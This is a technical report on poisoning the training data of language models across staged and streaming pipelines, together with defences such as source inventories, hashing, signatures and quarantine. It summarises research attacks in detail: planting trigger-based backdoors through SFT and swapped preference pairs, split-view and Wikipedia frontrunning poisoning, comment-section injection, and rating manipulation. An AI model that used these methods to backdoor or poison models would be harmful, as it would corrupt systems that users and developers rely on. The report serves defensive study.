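# Poisoned data in multi-stage and streaming training pipelines: how it gets through and how to screen for it

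## How models are trained in stages and on streams, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. According to the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Language models are now trained in several stages, each on different data, and some keep learning from new data while they are in use. NIST adds that, with generative models, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the applications.

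A *stage* is one training run in such a sequence. It has its own data and objective, and it starts from the model the previous run produced. A *source* is any party or channel that supplies data, such as a web crawl, a labelling contractor or users who send feedback.

### The stages of a language model

Most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). Commercial models are often much larger and may differ in their proportions, but the order of the stages is typical.

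Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The data is plain text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective, which training maximises, as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sum goes up whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. Whether the text is true, or who wrote it, makes no difference to the formula.

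For Olmo 3 this text came to about 5.9 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 13.6% from scientific PDFs, and 6.9% from code on GitHub. Anyone who publishes a web page could therefore supply training text. The team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents, which is too many to select by hand. Software filtered them for spam, length and language and removed duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion.

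The team then trains the model on 100 billion chosen tokens in a shorter run it calls midtraining. This data is weighted towards mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Much of it was generated by other language models, including other companies' models such as Google's Gemini, which supplied step-by-step reasoning. A further run trains the model to handle long documents.

At this point the model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to address that. The data consists of prompts paired with responses, and the model again learns by predicting the next token (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to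 prompt $x$. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give whatever response the record contains, good or bad. Human annotators write some of these responses and models write others. The Olmo team took prompts from other open collections and generated the reasoning and answers by machine. Sanderson and colleagues note that SFT data, like the preference data used in the next stage, often comes from third parties, and that developers cannot always verify it in full.

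In preference training each record holds one prompt and two answers, and someone has marked one answer as better. There are two common ways to use such pairs. The older one begins by training a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, then adjusts the language model to maximise

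$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty: KL measures how far the new model $\pi$ has drifted from the SFT model $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a reward model. It maximises

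$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the SFT model.

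In these formulas, the direction of training depends on which answer is marked as preferred, so an attacker can reverse a record's effect by swapping its two answers. The SFT model is also both the starting point and the reference, so if someone has poisoned the SFT data, the penalty for drifting keeps the new model close to a poisoned one.

The last stage in Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits tasks whose results a program can check. The developer supplies questions with known answers, the model writes responses, and a fixed rule compares each response with the answer and returns a reward. OLMo-Detect used two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions that software can check for compliance. The reward doesn't depend on human opinion, so an attacker has no preference labels to swap, but can still target the choice of questions. *Backdoors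 in RLVR* (2026) reports planting hidden behaviour with about 200 poisoned samples, regardless of the dataset's size.

The order of stages is not fixed. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a method that applies reinforcement learning to raw internet text. The model predicts a passage, and the reward depends on how well the prediction matches the passage on the page, so whoever wrote the page also determines which predictions are rewarded.

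### Models that learn from a stream

Some models keep training, with no final stage, on a *stream* of data that arrives over time. The developer trains on the stream in batches, often without access to earlier ones. *Continual learning* means training one model on such a sequence of batches or tasks while trying to keep what it learned before.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, set this out formally. Tasks arrive in order, $t=1,\dots,T$, each with a dataset $D_t$ of $n_t$ examples, and at step $t$ only $D_t$ is available. In the family of methods they analyse, the new weights $w_t$ are those that minimise

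$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\frac{1}{2}\left\|w-w_{t-1}\right\|^2_{H_t}$$

The first term is the model's average error on the new data. The second grows as the weights move away from their previous values $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ determines how steeply. A heavy penalty preserves old knowledge but limits how much the model can learn from new data. With a light penalty, the model learns quickly but may overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They call preserving old knowledge stability and learning from new data plasticity, and no setting maximizes both. The penalty also preserves old errors, so if an earlier poisoned batch has already shifted $w_{t-1}$, the second term holds the model near the shifted values.

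The Olmo team faced the same conflict when it trained its model to handle long documents. In early experiments, a mix with 66% long documents lowered scores on a set of ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a mix with 34% lowered them by 0.8. The team then blended in plenty of the earlier, shorter material, which is possible only if that material is still available.

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) study the harder case, in which the trainer keeps no old examples ("exemplar-free"). In their scenario, the trainer gets data for an image classifier from several providers. The providers cannot see the model or each other's data, and they do not know when the trainer will use what they supply. In most of the experiments, the classifier learns 100 classes over six tasks, with fifty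 in the first task and ten in each of the others.

### Kinds of poisoning

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. *Targeted poisoning* needs no trigger and changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. An *availability attack* also needs no trigger, but it lowers the model's accuracy in general. Some authors, including Pawlak and colleagues, call this indiscriminate poisoning.

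NIST notes that a backdoor attacker has to influence both the training data and the inputs the model receives later, since somebody must present the trigger. The other two kinds of poisoning don't require influence over later inputs. With a public chatbot, the attacker can easily meet this requirement by typing the trigger.

NIST says that availability attacks are usually detectable from standard performance measures because accuracy drops sharply. But a model with a backdoor behaves normally on clean inputs, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may find nothing wrong. Researchers, who do know the trigger, report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the fraction of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Allowing several attempts at each prompt generally gives a higher ASR than allowing one, so testers should report the number of attempts with the ASR.

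The reassuring part of NIST's remark needs a qualification for streams, because a drop in accuracy is visible only on tasks that someone measures. Pawlak and colleagues look for damage on the tasks before and after the poisoned one. An operator who tests the model after each delivery only on that delivery's task would miss such damage.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls an attack dirty-label if the attacker manipulates labels and clean-label if not. NIST's clean-label example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared security platform but antivirus software assigns the label. Checking labels for errors does little against clean-label attacks, since the labels may all be correct.

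Model poisoning is a separate threat in which the attacker alters the weights directly. It matters to anyone who builds on a third party's model, and inspecting their own data will not reveal it.

### What an attacker may control

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and knows. For data poisoning, it must specify how many records the attacker can change and how much they can change each one, which stages or batches those records enter, and how much the attacker knows about the model and the rest of the data.

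NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything, including the training data and the model's architecture, while black-box attackers know almost nothing and may at most be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), a position paper, says that researchers studying language models typically assume an attacker controls the data of one stage and does not know which data or algorithms come afterwards.

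Work on streams has often assumed that the attacker has far more access. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier attacks on continual learning; four required access to the data of several tasks, and four required access to the model during training. Their own attacker has neither kind of access. Hu and Duan, by contrast, assume a strong attacker who knows the current model and dataset. They vary how many tasks the attacker can poison (a fixed number, or a number that grows in step with the stream), how large each change may be, and whether the changes push the data in a consistent direction or only add noise that averages out to zero.

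Both choices are reasonable, but they support different conclusions. A defence that works against Hu and Duan's attacker should also work against weaker attackers with the same poisoning budget. An ordinary supplier could carry out any attack that works for Pawlak's ill-informed provider.

Sanderson and colleagues consider a single attacker who poisons several stages using the same trigger. They also consider separate attackers, one per stage, who don't know each other's data, budgets or aims.

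### Share of a stage and share of the total

An attacker's share of the training data depends on whether the developer measures it over the whole collection or over a single update. A hypothetical supplier who contributes 10,000 records to a collection of 10 million holds 0.1% of the data. If the developer shuffles everything together and trains once, each poisoned record is mixed with 999 from other sources. If the developer instead updates the model each time a delivery arrives, the supplier provides all the data for one update, and no other data offsets its effect on the weights during that update. Under a 1% limit per source, the developer would accept this supplier's data when measuring over the whole collection and reject it when measuring over each update.

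Pawlak and colleagues base their argument on this difference. They observe that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, because any one provider supplies a small share of a large joint dataset. That assumption can fail in a sequence of tasks, where one provider may supply all the data for a task.

Real pipelines show the same effect in milder form. Olmo 3's pretraining text included 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 0.04% of that stage. Its midtraining text included 3.0 billion tokens from Wiki To RCQA, a set of machine-written questions and answers, which made up 3% of that stage. The two sources are nearly the same size, but the second makes up about seventy times as large a share of its stage. The team also repeated material that it rated highly, which increased that material's share. FineMath, a collection of web pages about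 mathematics, makes up 0.37% of the pretraining pool but 2.56% of the text the model trained on.

Percentages in research papers need the same care. Sanderson and colleagues give their SFT poison as a fraction of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, not of all 24,500 SFT examples. A poison ratio of 2% therefore means 90 records, or 0.37% of the stage. Here, *share of a stage* means the share of all data in that stage, and *share of the total* means the share of all training data.

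### When a test of one part misleads

Developers and auditors tend to test what they have at hand, such as the latest data delivery or the model after one stage. This can overstate or understate the danger. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning* notes that poison from instruction tuning, a form of SFT, may lose its effect during later preference training, so a test straight after SFT would overstate the danger. Sanderson and colleagues describe the opposite error, the "single-attacker illusion", in which attackers who each look negligible when evaluated alone have a non-negligible effect together. Testing one task can also mislead in a stream, because a poisoned task can harm performance on tasks whose own data was clean. Anyone who runs or audits such a pipeline therefore needs to know when testing a single stage or task gives the wrong answer about the finished model.

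## Recording where the data comes from and who can change it

A defence starts with an inventory of every data source in the pipeline. For each source, the defender records who can write to it, when its content stops changing, which stages train on it, what share of each stage's data it supplies, and what check it passes before training.

The first of these, who can write to the source, is the easiest to get wrong. It includes everyone whose text may end up in the records, and the company that delivers the data may have written none of it. For example, a seller of instruction data may employ subcontractors, who may copy text from public websites.

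The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) similarly advises organisations to trace where data originated and to log the path it takes through an AI system. The agency wrote the guide with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's announcement of 22 May 2025, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*.

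### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a language model on a trillion tokens, then uses 200,000 examples for SFT and 50,000 pairs for preference training. After release, the developer updates the model monthly on 10,000 user ratings. The figures in this inventory are invented.

| Source | Who can write to it | When it stops changing | Share of each stage | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
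| Web crawl | Site owners, buyers of lapsed domains, anyone who can post a comment | When the crawler fetches each page | Pretraining 90% | Filters for spam, language and quality |
| Bought instruction set | The seller, its subcontractors, and authors of any text they copied | On delivery | SFT 50% | Staff read 500 records |
| Contractor preferences | Individual annotators and their managers | At the end of each weekly batch | SFT 10%, preference training 100% | A second annotator repeats 5% of the pairs |
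| User feedback | Anyone with an account | At the monthly cut-off | Monthly update 100% | None |
| Model-generated data | Staff, the supplier of the generating model, and anyone who can write to the text it works from | When the generation run ends | Pretraining 10%, SFT 40% | Same filters as the web crawl |

User feedback is the only source without a check, but a developer who reviewed the sources from largest to smallest would reach it last.

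The contractor's data appears in two stages because the developer reuses the preferred answers as SFT examples. Real pipelines do this too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the preferred responses from a public preference dataset for SFT and then the same dataset for DPO. They kept that data clean and assumed an attacker who could write only to the pretraining corpus, but a dishonest annotator could get poisoned data into both stages of such a pipeline with one set of records.

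The last row, generated pretraining text, needs the most care. If that text consists of rewritten web pages, people who can write to the web can influence all of the pretraining data, not just the 90% the table lists under the crawl. Rewriting also hides the text's web origin. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted several kinds of poison into web documents and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase them. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, trigger strings in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting removes most poison that looks artificial but leaves most false claims written in ordinary prose. The inventory should list the inputs of every generated dataset as well as the model that produced it.

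### How outsiders write to a web corpus

Early work on this question mainly covered image datasets. Publishers of the largest ones often release only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

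Researchers estimated that an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images. Collecting the list for COYO-700M took almost a year, so 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains the day it came out. An attacker could have bought those domains for under $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

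Researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. This changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of trials, even though the attacker had no control over the captions.

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from periodic snapshots, such as Wikipedia's. Volunteers revert many malicious edits within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches that article stays in the snapshot permanently. The snapshots ran on a published schedule and in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, a tactic the team calls frontrunning. The team made no edits, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%. These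 estimates ignore bans on abusive accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, both of which would lower them considerably.

Wikipedia, however, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an outsider could reach the rest of the web through comment sections, using automated posting of the kind that spreads propaganda. Their attacker owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. They split the chance that a comment enters the corpus into three parts:

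$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured, injectable})$$

The first factor is the chance that a page accepts comments. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. The second factor is the chance that a poisoned comment survives plain-text extraction. The team replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with poisoned ones and ran the extraction software, which kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. The third factor is the chance of passing Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages that reached each filter, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.13%.

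That figure is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents, but it assumes an attacker who comments on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. It also counts pages that require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without one. If the filters treat those pages like the others, an attacker without accounts would reach about 0.03% of documents. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show, and the team tested posting only on its own local WordPress installation.

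A successful attack may need far fewer documents than that. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor regardless of model size. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included, which is feasible with automated posting.

The filters did little to distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds did not significantly raise their survival rate either. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the rest of the page.

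Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a controlled amount of poison that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often a model gave the favoured company's version of a sentence the higher probability. For the largest model, poison amounting to 0.001% of tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After SFT on clean data, the poisoned model scored 53.6% and the clean one 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone. The comments averaged 37.5 words, a small part of most pages, so a given share of documents corresponds to a much smaller share of tokens.

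The same method ruled out advertisements as a route. Advertising networks let outsiders place content on other people's pages, but the team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The crawler saves a page before its scripts run, when almost all the slots are empty.

"Web crawl" is therefore too coarse an entry for the inventory. Comments and articles on the same page have different writers, and a developer who records them separately can remove the comments or filter them more strictly. Graf and colleagues suggest both, along with flagging pages with open comment forms and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added.

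### Poisoning through user ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far a user could change what a chatbot states as fact by rating its answers. The attacker chooses the prompts and votes on the model's answers, but has no other access. The attacker writes prompts that make the model give a false answer some of the time, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones.

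In the main experiments, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 simulated ratings, using KTO, a method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals instead of pairs of responses. The attacker supplied 10% of the ratings. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the trained model chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a standard test of general ability hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

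The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original knowledge about the invented animal and about financial news. The team needed 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, to get false answers in 16% of responses. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after training on the 2,000 ratings. With DPO, the team reports an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The team calls this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 65%. A multiple-choice result is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot will tell its users, except perhaps when the attacker wants to reinforce something the model already tends to do.

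Diluting the poisoned ratings with ordinary ones did not remove their effect. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% with no poison. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are only a few. The experiment is a reason not to rely on dilution, and to record how many ratings each source supplies as well as its share of the data. In the worked example, a single user could supply 100 ratings in a month and make up only 1% of the update.

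NSA also advises organisations to retest a model whenever they introduce new data or user feedback, and to protect that feedback to the same standard as training data. The feedback row of the example table lists no check, so it would not meet this advice.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that anyone has used these routes in a real attack. Carlini and colleagues looked in two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one match in the smaller dataset, a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image. They found no malicious cases in the sample they checked from LAION-400M.

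In a more recent case, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group that investigates disinformation, audited Common Crawl and reported the audit in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). According to DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* page, the audit found material from Pravda and Glassbridge, two networks of propaganda sites, with "further signs of LLM ingestion". DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but presence in Common Crawl alone does not prove this, because developers discard most of the crawl before training. It also does not show whether the publishers were targeting language models or human readers. The audit is still a good reason to look for such domains in one's own corpus.

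Some reports of poisoned training data are probably about pages that chatbots found through web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false article about his skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is very fast for a training run, so the chatbots more likely found the page by searching the web while answering. If so, removing the page or blocking the site would solve the problem without changing the model.

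None of these cases proves that deliberately poisoned training data changed the behaviour of a deployed language model. An operator without an inventory would have trouble proving it even after an attack, because nobody could trace the bad behaviour to a source.

### Keeping data unchanged after it arrives

Several well-known security measures protect data between its arrival and the training run. They can show that the data has not changed since it arrived, but not that it wasn't already poisoned when the supplier sent it. Checking the content of records and limiting how much a source can influence training are separate tasks.

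A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. If a publisher lists the hash of every image, users can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard any images that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the publisher computed the hashes from unpoisoned images. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, they added hashes to six datasets. But hashes only help users who check them, and almost all the download tools for two older face datasets ignored the hashes already provided.

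Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared one dataset of 3.3 million images with the copy they had saved in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Sites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. A looser comparison that accepts images that look alike would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it. A developer who stores the files on first download avoids the problem, but then faces the storage and legal questions that led publishers to distribute addresses instead of images.

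Someone who can alter both a file and the list of hashes can replace the old hash with a new one. Digital signatures protect against this. The supplier signs the delivery with a secret key, and the developer verifies the signature with the matching public key, so an outsider cannot change the delivery unnoticed or send one in the supplier's name. NSA recommends that the original data be signed and that each person who revises it sign the revision. The signature will still be valid if the supplier is dishonest or an attacker has stolen its key, but it identifies which supplier's key signed the records.

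A fixed snapshot is a saved copy of the dataset that nobody may alter. It protects against later changes at the source and lets an auditor examine exactly what the model trained on. In continual learning, the developer must save each batch, even if the training method never uses it again. But a snapshot also preserves any poison already in the data when the developer took it, as can happen with Wikipedia snapshots.

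Quarantine addresses that weakness by leaving time between collection and use, so that moderators or readers can find malicious changes first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia's editors revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time would thus leave a fifth as much vandalism as holding it for five minutes. Another option is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors need an average time $\Delta$ to catch a malicious edit and copying takes a time $T$, the share of articles protected against an edit at a random moment is roughly

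$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With $\Delta$ at 2.5 hours and $T$ at 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from other accounts. Both methods also depend on someone checking the content, so they are less effective for small-language editions with few moderators and don't help with an abandoned blog. For user feedback, waiting helps only if the operator uses the time to investigate accounts, and waiting delays every update.

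A transformation log records the input, output, software version and person responsible for each filter, edit, translation or rewrite the developer applies to the data. NSA recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry in a signed, append-only database instead of overwriting the old one. It also tells developers to verify the database's certificate at each training run, and to stop training and audit the data if the check fails. These measures make it much harder for an insider to conceal tampering. The log also links each machine-written example to the web page it came from, so an operator who discovers a poisoned page can find every record derived from it.

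For the question of honesty, NSA relies on the suppliers. It suggests that buyers require them to certify formally that the data contains no material known to be compromised. This gives a buyer someone to hold responsible, but the certificate doesn't cover poison that nobody has discovered yet.

A web crawl has no supplier who could give such a certificate, and no trusted original from which to compute a hash. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker who controls one domain. It offers less protection against someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections, and it would discard accurate information that only one site publishes. NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better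 infrastructure exists. A company fine-tuning a model on its own documents can follow that advice, but anyone pretraining a general language model would find it hard, because such a model needs far more text than checked sources can supply.

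## Poison spread over instruction tuning and preference training

A developer may buy SFT data from one supplier and preference data from another and test each delivery separately, but such tests do not show how the two datasets interact. Sanderson and colleagues measured this interaction by poisoning the stages one at a time and then together.

### How the experiment worked

The attacker can replace a small share of the records in a stage but has no access to the training code or the weights. In the SFT data, the attacker picks harmful requests that the clean records refuse, adds the trigger to them, and replaces each refusal with a response that complies. In the preference data, the attacker adds the trigger to a prompt and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. In the main experiments, one attacker uses the same trigger in every stage.

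The team calls this label flipping, but the attacker has to edit prompts as well as labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only reverse labels in a fixed preference dataset. Annotators who only pick the better of two answers have the same limit, so they could not insert a trigger, but a vendor who delivers whole records or annotators who write their own prompts could.

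The team trained Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion). The SFT data combined refusals of harmful requests with general instructions. For preference training, the team used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons.

To measure ASR, the team gave each model 250 unseen harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and judged by hand whether the responses complied. The reported rates are consistent with one attempt per prompt (for example, 92.8% is 232 of 250). A reply that only offers to help counts as compliance, so ASR can overstate the harm. The team therefore also scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers.

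Before any preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusals in the SFT data gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, and the model still refused almost every request without the trigger.

### Why the next stage depends on the SFT model

Take a harmful request $x$ that contains the trigger, and compare an answer that complies, $y_h$, with a refusal, $y_r$. The DPO objective depends on how far training has moved these two answers relative to the SFT model:

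$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Rearranging this gives the odds that the finished model complies:

$$\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y_r\mid x)}\,e^{\Delta}$$

The model's final odds of complying are its odds after SFT multiplied by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$ from DPO. Suppose poisoned pairs produce $\Delta=7$, a factor of about 1,100. If the odds after SFT were one to a million, DPO raises them only to about one to 900. If SFT poison had already raised them to one to 100, DPO raises them to about 11 to one. Clean pairs that favour harmless answers can make $\Delta$ negative, which reduces the odds.

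PPO has a similar dependence. A model that maximised the PPO objective exactly would have

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the reward also multiplies the probabilities the SFT model started with. But PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, whereas DPO gets both answers from the dataset. If the SFT model almost never complies, a poisoned reward model rarely sees a harmful answer it could reward. If the SFT model often complies but the reward model is clean, the harmful answers score badly and become rare. An attacker using PPO may therefore need to poison both stages. This explanation fits the results below, although the experiments don't isolate it.

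### SFT followed by DPO

The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B after both stages. Percentages in the first column refer to the 4,500 refusal examples, and those in the third column to the preference pairs.

| SFT poison | Poisoned SFT records | DPO poison | ASR, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | Up to 180 | None | 0% |
| None | 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | About 23 | 1% | 100% |
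| 2% | 90 | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean DPO removed all visible signs of the SFT attack, and the larger models gave similar results. With 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, about 23 poisoned SFT records were enough to raise ASR to 100%. This combination also reached a high ASR earlier in training than 1.5% DPO poison alone. The team calls the effect additive, meaning that poison in each stage strengthens the attack. In the formula above, the effects add on the log-odds scale and cannot be summed as ASRs, because SFT poison followed by clean DPO gives an ASR of 0%.

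Sanderson and colleagues also add the 0.5% and 1% to get a budget of 1.5%. This is questionable because the percentages have different bases. The 0.5% is a share of the refusals and amounts to 0.09% of the SFT stage, while the 1% is a share of the preference pairs, or 100 records per 10,000 pairs.

Counting poisoned records instead of percentages changes the comparison. If the preference dataset has more than 4,500 pairs, splitting the poison as 0.5% plus 1% raises ASR with fewer records than 1.5% DPO poison alone. The team also describes 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that achieves less. But with more than 13,500 preference pairs, that combination contains fewer poisoned records than 0.5% plus 1%, so its lower ASR is unsurprising. An attacker who can write to only one dataset cannot split the poison between them.

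The team poisoned 0.5% of the SFT data in its main DPO experiments because that was the smallest share that let later DPO poisoning reach nearly 100%, so the result is a favourable case for the attacker. The gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 prompts, and repeating the training with different poisoned records could widen or narrow it.

The table also contradicts part of the "single-attacker illusion", the team's claim that each attacker looks negligible when tested alone. The claim holds for the SFT attacker, but an attacker who poisons 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. Testing the DPO stage with the right trigger would reveal this attack.

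*SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning just 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. However, a later experiment shows that a model can learn the poisoned preference without acting on it often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 10% poisoned pairs. Before training, Pythia showed the poisoned preference on 6.5% of the pairs and Qwen on 1.3%. Afterwards, both showed it on more than 98%, yet the attack success rate on new prompts was much lower. One likely reason is that DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers without making the preferred one likely. Auditors should therefore read what the model writes, because checking which answer it prefers may overstate the danger.

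### SFT followed by PPO

With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's preference data did not work. A clean reward model brought the SFT backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) close to zero at every model size, and poisoning up to 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect when the SFT data was clean. Poisoning 2% of the SFT data and 5% of the preference pairs together produced a high ASR in the larger models. The team calls the two attacks complementary. On Llama-3 8B, with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, even 0.5% SFT poison was enough for the trigger to lower the scores from the clean reward model.

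Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10% reward-model poison. If developers rehearse a training run on a small model to save money, that model may therefore pass a test that the full-size model would fail. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't cover models of commercial size. The caption of one chart of successful combined attacks names Qwen3 1.7B, which conflicts with the paper's text and its separate results for that model, so it is unclear which model produced the chart's numbers.

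Other evidence on poisoned reward models is mixed. *Backdoors in RLVR* also compares training methods and finds that reinforcement learning from preferences was the hardest to backdoor, even when the attacker poisoned both the reward model and the training prompts. However, *GREAT* (2025) reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that 1–5% poisoned data is enough to steer a model through preference training. The differences may come from the training setup. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights during DPO but used LoRA for PPO, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also used different learning rates and values of $\beta$. Their results therefore do not show that PPO itself is safer than DPO, and an operator should not assume that 5% poison in a reward model's data is harmless.

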